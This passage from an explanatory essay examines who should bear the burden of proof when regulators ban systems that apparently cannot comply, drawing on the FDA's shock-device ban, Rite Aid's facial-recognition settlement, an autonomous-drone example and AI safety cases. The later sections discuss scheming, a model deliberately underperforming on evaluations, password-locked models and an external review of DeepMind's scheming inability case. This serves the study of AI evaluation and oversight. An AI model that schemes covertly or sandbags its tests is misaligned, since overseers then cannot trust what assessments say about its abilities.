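This choice left the FDA with a problem much like the one a critic of a weapon faces under the incapacity rule, because one acceptable use protected all the others from a ban. To ban the devices for the Center's patients, the FDA would also have had to ban them for smokers, even though it had found the risks to smokers acceptable.

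The court ruled against the FDA without deciding whether its evidence was strong enough. The Center's side had also argued that the agency's findings were not supported by "substantial evidence". In American administrative law, this standard requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which can be less than "more likely than not". The FDA might well have met it.

The court later declined to reconsider, and Disability Scoop's *Court Won't Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) reported that the Center could continue using the devices. In 2022 Congress amended the law so that the FDA could ban a device for a particular use. The agency proposed a new ban in March 2024, again limited to the devices' use for self-injury and aggression. The new information it had reviewed supported its earlier conclusions about the risks and benefits,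 according to ACL's *FDA Proposes New Ban*.

Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that an official agenda gave May 2026 as the expected date for the final rule. The FDA had not issued the rule by the end of that month. More than ten years after first proposing a ban, it still had no lasting one in place.

If the FDA is right about the devices, that delay has harmed patients. If the Center is right, a ban would deprive people of a treatment when other facilities could not help them, which is a good reason to require evidence before imposing one. But much of the delay since 2021 had little to do with evidence. The FDA had to start again because the law had allowed it to ban a device but not a particular use of one, and its second review reached the same conclusions as the first.

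### Making the user control the risks

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, used a different approach in its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers whom the system wrongly matched. The FTC alleged that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this harm.

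The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also required the company to stop using any automated biometric system to track customers or flag them as security risks if it could not control the system's risks to customers.

The FTC based its case on what Rite Aid had failed to do, such as test the accuracy of its facial recognition system. A company's own records can prove that kind of failure. The FTC did not have to show that facial recognition can never identify shoplifters fairly. For later systems, the order put the burden on Rite Aid, since a company that didn't know whether it could control a system's errors would have had trouble justifying its use. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much control would have been enough.

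This solution works best when the company that uses a system also understands it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually assumes a regulated firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. They argue that AI weakens both assumptions. The company that trains a model knows some of its faults but not how customers will use it. Customers know what they need the model to do but may not know its faults, because suppliers keep them confidential or haven't discovered them. Some risks appear only when someone combines products from several suppliers.

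Waymo develops its own driving system and runs the service, so it is in a good position to investigate why its cars enter construction zones. Rite Aid, which bought its technology from outside vendors, could have counted false matches in its shops but could not have retrained the vendors' models. A rule that puts the whole burden of proof on a user like Rite Aid may keep a good system out of use because the supplier will not share its test results.

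Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match their contribution to the risk, their knowledge and their ability to prevent harm. This seems fairer than holding the user responsible for everything. It would also give the regulator better evidence, if each duty is specific enough that suppliers cannot blame one another.

### When the law forbids an ability

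Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI "nudification" systems, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. For a harmful ability like this one, the difficulty of proof is reversed. A regulator can prove that a system has the ability by getting a single such image out of it, while the developer might have to prove that the system cannot produce one.

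How much each side has to prove depends on whether a ban of this kind is based on the system's purpose, its ability or its lack of safeguards.

If the ban depends on the app's purpose, the regulator can use the app's advertisements, its instructions and the way the company makes money as evidence. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs is easy to condemn without examining its model. But a company could sell the same model as a general photo editor and let users discover that it can also undress people.

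If the ban depends on ability alone, it will cover many more systems. A general image generator that has learned what bodies look like, and can edit a photograph of a particular person, may be able to produce these images even if its developer has trained it to refuse. A developer who claims that it can't would have to rule out an elicitation gap. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dangerous biology, would provide better evidence than a record of refusals, but could also make the model worse at legitimate work such as medical illustration.

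If the ban is based on missing safeguards, the regulator has to show that the developer left out reasonable protections or that those protections fail too easily. Testers can measure how often a filter fails against a fixed set of attacks, so neither side has to establish what the model could do under every possible prompt. The developer can keep a useful general model and pay for the filter, monitoring and repeated tests. This approach protects people less well if users can download the weights, because they can then run the model without the filter.

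## A burden of proof regulators could apply to learned systems

"Burden of proof" covers two duties, which a regulator can assign to different parties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to raise a question. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision-maker is still unsure after seeing all the evidence. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that judges must reach a judgment even when the law has a gap, and that burden rules settle cases in which the evidence is insufficient.

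Suppose a critic wants a ban on the drone that mistakes ambulances for trucks. The regulator could require the critic to produce evidence of repeated failures, and then require the army to produce the results of its attempts to fix them. The critic could still carry the burden of persuasion, and so lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. Dividing the duty to produce evidence this way makes sense because a critic can film the drone attacking ambulances, but only the army can retrain it.

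### How courts treat negative facts

Courts often have to decide whether something did not happen. *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case Guinea brought to the International Court of Justice, concerned Diallo's detention and expulsion in 1995 and 1996 by the authorities of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court started from the general rule that whoever alleges a fact must prove it. But when someone claims that a public authority denied him a procedural right, neither side bears the burden alone. The court does not usually make the claimant prove that the procedure was not followed, because an authority that followed it can generally produce the documents. The court added that missing documents do not always mean that the authority broke the rule, since some duties create no paperwork.

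The DRC said it had released Diallo in November 1995 and rearrested him the following January. It had no record of this, so the court found that he had been detained continuously for 66 days. Guinea also alleged that guards had threatened to kill him, but the court rejected this claim because Guinea had no evidence. The court therefore held the lack of records against the state only where the state would normally have kept some.

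An army that seriously tried to make its drone comply would have training logs and test results, so a regulator could reasonably count their absence against the army. But their absence would suggest that the army had not tried, rather than that the drone could not comply. Incapacity is also a much broader negative than "nobody released him in November", because it covers configurations that nobody has built, which therefore have no records.

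A stronger reason to shift the burden is that one side holds most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this argument to AI developers, citing Judge Weeramantry of the ICJ. In a dissent on nuclear tests, he argued that the burden should shift when damage may be irreversible and the party causing the threat holds most of the information about it.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about education plans for children with disabilities. The parents wanted schools to have to prove that a disputed plan was adequate. The court said their most plausible argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows, but it ruled against them because the law already gave parents a realistic chance to get the evidence and an expert who could match the school's.

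Access to evidence can therefore partly replace shifting the burden of proof. If critics or a regulator can examine the weights and retrain the model, it is fairer to make them prove their case. But access may not be enough. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) studies how someone injured by a cleaning robot, a delivery drone or a classroom robot might prove what went wrong. It describes serious difficulties even for an expert with the defendant's documents, training data and logs, and concludes that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

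### Four ways to divide the burden

A rule could require the regulator to prove incapacity before banning a system. The best argument for this rule is that a permanent ban is severe, and a government that had to prove nothing could ban any product that frightened voters. The rule works well where the proof is short, as with a pressure plate or a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. But it will rarely lead to a ban on a large neural network, because the regulator has to rule out configurations that only the developer could build.

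Regulators could instead require the developer to prove compliance before anyone uses the system, as Britain does for self-driving cars. *Affirmative safety* (2024) observes that high-risk industries with mature risk management already put the burden on the developer or manufacturer. Compliance is also easier to prove than inherent incapability, since the developer needs only one configuration that works. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would likewise require developers to demonstrate safety, but adds that governments must build the capacity to check developers' claims. However, this rule also keeps out compliant systems whose developers cannot afford to prove compliance.

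A presumption of incapacity lies between these. After defined failures, the law would treat the system as incapable until its owner demonstrated one working configuration. European law already uses a presumption based on a fact that is easy to check. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For the drone, the presumption might apply if it spared fewer than 99% of ambulances in the owner's best configuration and failed again after an attempted repair.

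The best argument for presuming incapacity is that a single configuration that complies would refute it, and the owner is best able to find one. The regulator also does not have to believe that the system is incapable. It only has to establish the failures that trigger the presumption, and then the owner has to respond.

The test for rebutting the presumption needs careful design. Suppose the owner has to show 299 trials in a row without an attack on an ambulance. A drone that spares ambulances in 99.5% of trials would pass only 22% of the time, so this test would usually reject a compliant system. It could also accept an inadequate one. If the owner submitted 100 inadequate configurations that each spared ambulances in 98.5% of trials, there would be a 67% chance that at least one passed by luck. A test of 3,000 trials that allows up to 20 attacks would make both errors less likely. The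 99.5% drone would pass about 92% of the time, and the chance that any of the 100 inadequate configurations passed would be below 1%. The drone would still have to do its job in every trial, because otherwise the owner could pass by submitting one that never fires.

Finally, a regulator could ban a named configuration for a limited time, without deciding whether the system is incapable. An order might forbid flying the drone at night for 12 months with its current weights, camera and threshold. The main advantage of such a ban is that it requires proof only of what tests can establish, which is how a particular configuration behaves in particular conditions. The regulator can also impose it quickly, and a mistaken ban expires on its own. The owner could try to evade it by changing one setting slightly and calling the result a new configuration, so the order should also cover minor variants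 until one of them passes a test.

### How much a failed search proves

Suppose that, before any tests, a regulator thinks it 10% likely that the drone is incapable of compliance. Testers then search for a compliant configuration and find none. How far this should change the regulator's mind depends on the miss rate, *m*, which is how often such testers fail to find an ability that exists. If they never mistake a bad configuration for a good one, the same reasoning as for an inspection of the network gives a probability of incapacity of

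0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*m*)

The miss rates in the table are invented, and the percentages for the standards of proof are illustrative. "Clear and convincing" is an American standard that falls between the other two.

| Miss rate | Probability of incapacity | More likely than not (over 50%) | Clear and convincing (say 75%) | Beyond reasonable doubt (say 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | no | no | no |
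| 5% | 69% | yes | no | no |
| 1% | 92% | yes | yes | no |

In all three rows, the testers report that they found nothing. With this prior, the miss rate has to be below about 11% to make incapacity more likely than not, and below about 0.6% to make it 95% likely.

A regulator could estimate the testers' miss rate by testing them on password-locked models. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 11% of hidden abilities, the testers would have to find 26 out of 26, or 299 out of 299 to show that they miss fewer than 1%.

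Using more than one team helps if the teams make different mistakes. If two teams each miss 30% of abilities independently, both will miss a given ability 9% of the time, and the probability of incapacity rises to 55%. If both use the same prompts and training data, the second team may add almost nothing.

The prior also matters greatly. If it is 50%, a search with a 30% miss rate raises the probability to 77%. If it is 1%, even a search with a 1% miss rate raises it only to about 50%. The two sides will argue over the prior, and the regulator should base it on evidence from outside the search, such as the physics of the camera or the contents of the training data.

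### When the evidence is strong enough for a ban

A regulator can make two mistakes. It can ban a system that could have complied, at a cost *A* in lost benefits, or it can allow a system that cannot comply, at a cost *B* in harm. Both costs depend on what people would use instead, which may be a worse weapon or a tired soldier. If *q* is the probability of incapacity, a ban has the lower expected cost when

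*qB* > (1 − *q*)*A*, which means *q* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

If a mistaken ban and a mistaken permission are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, or "more likely than not". A 95% threshold implies that a mistaken ban is 19 times as bad. That ratio may be fair for imprisoning people, but it is hard to defend for grounding a drone.

The threshold also depends on how long the ban lasts. In another invented example, each year of use produces one unit of good if the drone is compliant and four units of harm if it is incapable. For a one-year ban, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose instead that the drone has ten years of service left, and the regulator has to choose between a permanent ban and one more year of use, followed by a review that will settle whether the drone can comply. A mistaken ban would lose ten units of good and a mistaken permission would do four units of harm, so the threshold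 is 10/14, or 71%.

A 27% probability of incapacity would therefore justify the one-year ban but not the permanent one, and 69% would fall just short of justifying a permanent ban. In this example, a one-year ban followed by the review is better than a permanent ban even at 92%. The one-year ban prevents the same harm, and if the drone turns out to be capable, the loss is only one unit. A permanent ban makes more sense if reviews are expensive, if they seldom settle anything, or if the owner can keep applying until the regulator gives in.

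The law of war does not let an army excuse unlawful attacks by pointing to a weapon's benefits. The formula helps only in deciding what to do while nobody knows whether the weapon can comply. Legislators should set the ratio of *A* to *B*, or at least debate it in public, because testers have no special knowledge of how many mistaken bans are justified to prevent the destruction of one ambulance.

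### Arguments that a model cannot do harm

AI companies already claim that their systems lack certain abilities, though these are harmful ones. They present these claims in safety cases, the kind of structured argument that California requires from developers of driverless cars.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference).

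To argue inability, testers list the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. They then design safer "proxy tasks" that the model would have to manage to be capable of this, such as answering basic questions about biological weapons. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations of these tasks and check that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, that the model will not acquire them while in use, and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse it. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning is reliable for this purpose, so they recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

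*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. In one example, testers assess whether a model could raise someone with no technical skills to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. They test this with puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, and set the pass mark by estimating how well people at each level would do. Testers should start with the least sophisticated attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. They then improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain.

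The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be wrong even though the evidence seems to support it. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly, or a hostile government may have better training data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities, as in the drone calculation.

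A weapons reviewer could use both the easy tasks and the margin. If the drone attacks clearly marked ambulances at noon, from 50 metres, on an empty road, it will almost certainly attack them at night from high up. A drone that spares only 60% of them at noon is also less likely to reach 99% with an untried setting than one that spares 98.8%.

But a regulator has to be cautious in the opposite direction. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative limits that treat a model as dangerous before it clearly is, because a company that wrongly concludes its model is incapable of harm will release a dangerous model. The regulator's risk is banning a useful system that could have complied, so it should require the system to fall well short of compliance before making a finding of incapability permanent.

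### What happened when outsiders checked one

Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

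*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and its tests, but judged that the tests gave only "weak confirmation" that Gemini lacked the ability in real use, and "moderate confirmation" that it did not reliably show such stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, and had not made clear whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory.

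The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither failure depended on concealment, which casts doubt on using stealth as a proxy for the ability to cause severe harm. Better test scores could not fix that problem. A regulator would make a similar mistake by inferring that a drone could not recognise ambulances because it could not read their emblems.

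Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, then tried to apply DeepMind's case to an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent. The case relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. They therefore suggest that DeepMind had really made a control argument, which is like arguing that the robber is in jail rather than that he is an infant.

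Researchers expected arguments from inability to work only for a short time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used one in its sketch of an early safety case, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicted that such arguments would eventually fail as systems advanced. By August 2026, Barrett and colleagues thought these arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable models. A finding that a general-purpose model is incapable of compliance may become outdated just as quickly, because the next version may be able to comply. A finding about a small vision network should hold for longer if nobody retrains the network.

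### What a regulator would need

A regulator would need legal access to the model's weights, or at least the right to have someone fine-tune the model and change its tools and safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment usually gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Likewise, the best behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how well the model could comply. That bound will usually be lower if testers can only write prompts than if they can also retrain the model.

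The testers should not depend on either side for the result they report. The closest precedent that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* mentions is the evaluator METR's work reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had limited contact with the company and did not see its unpublished safety documents. A company facing a ban may refuse to let outsiders in, so a regulator would need a legal right to place testers inside it, as bank regulators place examiners inside large banks. The company could ask for narrow redactions to protect its secrets but should not be able to veto the testers' report.

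Every finding should also have an expiry date and specify exactly what it covers, including the weights, sensors, safeguards, operating conditions and pass rate. Clymer and colleagues propose that approvals last for a fixed "deployment window", after which the developer needs a new assessment, and that regulators revoke them earlier if new evidence undermines the case. A finding of incapacity should work the same way. Hernandez Delgado suggests that material retraining or a sharp increase in capability could trigger a new compliance review of an AI agent.

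If a finding lapsed whenever the weights changed, however, an owner could escape it by briefly retraining the model. The owner of a retrained drone should have to produce some evidence that the change affects the reason for the finding, such as several hundred new images of ambulances and better results on them. The regulator should then have to test the new version within a fixed period, so that the ban doesn't remain in force after the problem is fixed.

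### Objections from developers and armies

Developers can fairly object to having to prove things they do not control. If the regulator assigned each duty to the party with the relevant knowledge, as Reed and colleagues propose, the company that trained the drone's model would have to produce evidence about the model, and the army evidence about the configuration and operating conditions. A small company may also be unable to pay for 3,000 trials. A public test range would help, and would cost less than losing a good product because its maker ran out of money.

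Any of these rules will sometimes keep a useful system out of service, and in war the people it would have helped may die. Schmitt objected to an early ban because autonomous weapons might spare more civilians than soldiers do. That is a good reason to avoid permanent and general bans based on weak evidence, but a weaker objection to a 12-month order against night flights, because the army can keep using the drone by day and collect the evidence needed to lift the order. The regulator should also count the civilians whom a ban would endanger as part of *A*, and publish its estimate.

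Military secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. An army will not publish the images its drone uses or the conditions in which it fails, since an enemy could exploit both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends controlled disclosure for sensitive evidence, in which the developer states that the evidence exists, explains its role in the argument and, where possible, shows it to trusted reviewers. Security-cleared testers from outside the defence ministry could see all the drone evidence and publish only the requirement, the pass rate, the number of trials and the result.

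Secrecy should not count as proof. In the Diallo case, the DRC said that compelling reasons of national security had justified expelling Diallo without a hearing. The ICJ held that a state cannot decide this for itself and must demonstrate that such reasons existed, which the DRC had not done. Similarly, an army that refused to show its evidence to anyone would fail to rebut a presumption of incapacity. This rule could work within a country whose government accepts outside review of its weapons, but enforcing it between countries would require an agreement that does not yet exist.

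Safety engineers have long worried that a duty to prove safety produces documents rather than safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the result "paper safety" and criticise AI safety cases for relying on tests around the time of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes do not crash. They also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that outside experts present a "risk case" against each system, as if it were on trial. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases.

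Their criticism is strongest against a rule that requires developers to prove compliance before use, because a company can satisfy an inattentive regulator with a long report. It is weaker against a presumption that only a working configuration can rebut, because the drone has to fly past ambulances that the regulator chose. Companies could still train for the test, so the regulator should change the cases each time and keep recording failures after approval.

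Paperwork may also become less informative as AI systems write more of it. Barrett and colleagues warn that such documents can look coherent even when nobody understands them. They propose requiring the person who approves a system to explain the argument for it, predict what the system will do, and say what would change their mind. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. A regulator could start with a simple version by asking the officer who signs the approval to predict, before the trials, how many ambulances the drone will attack.
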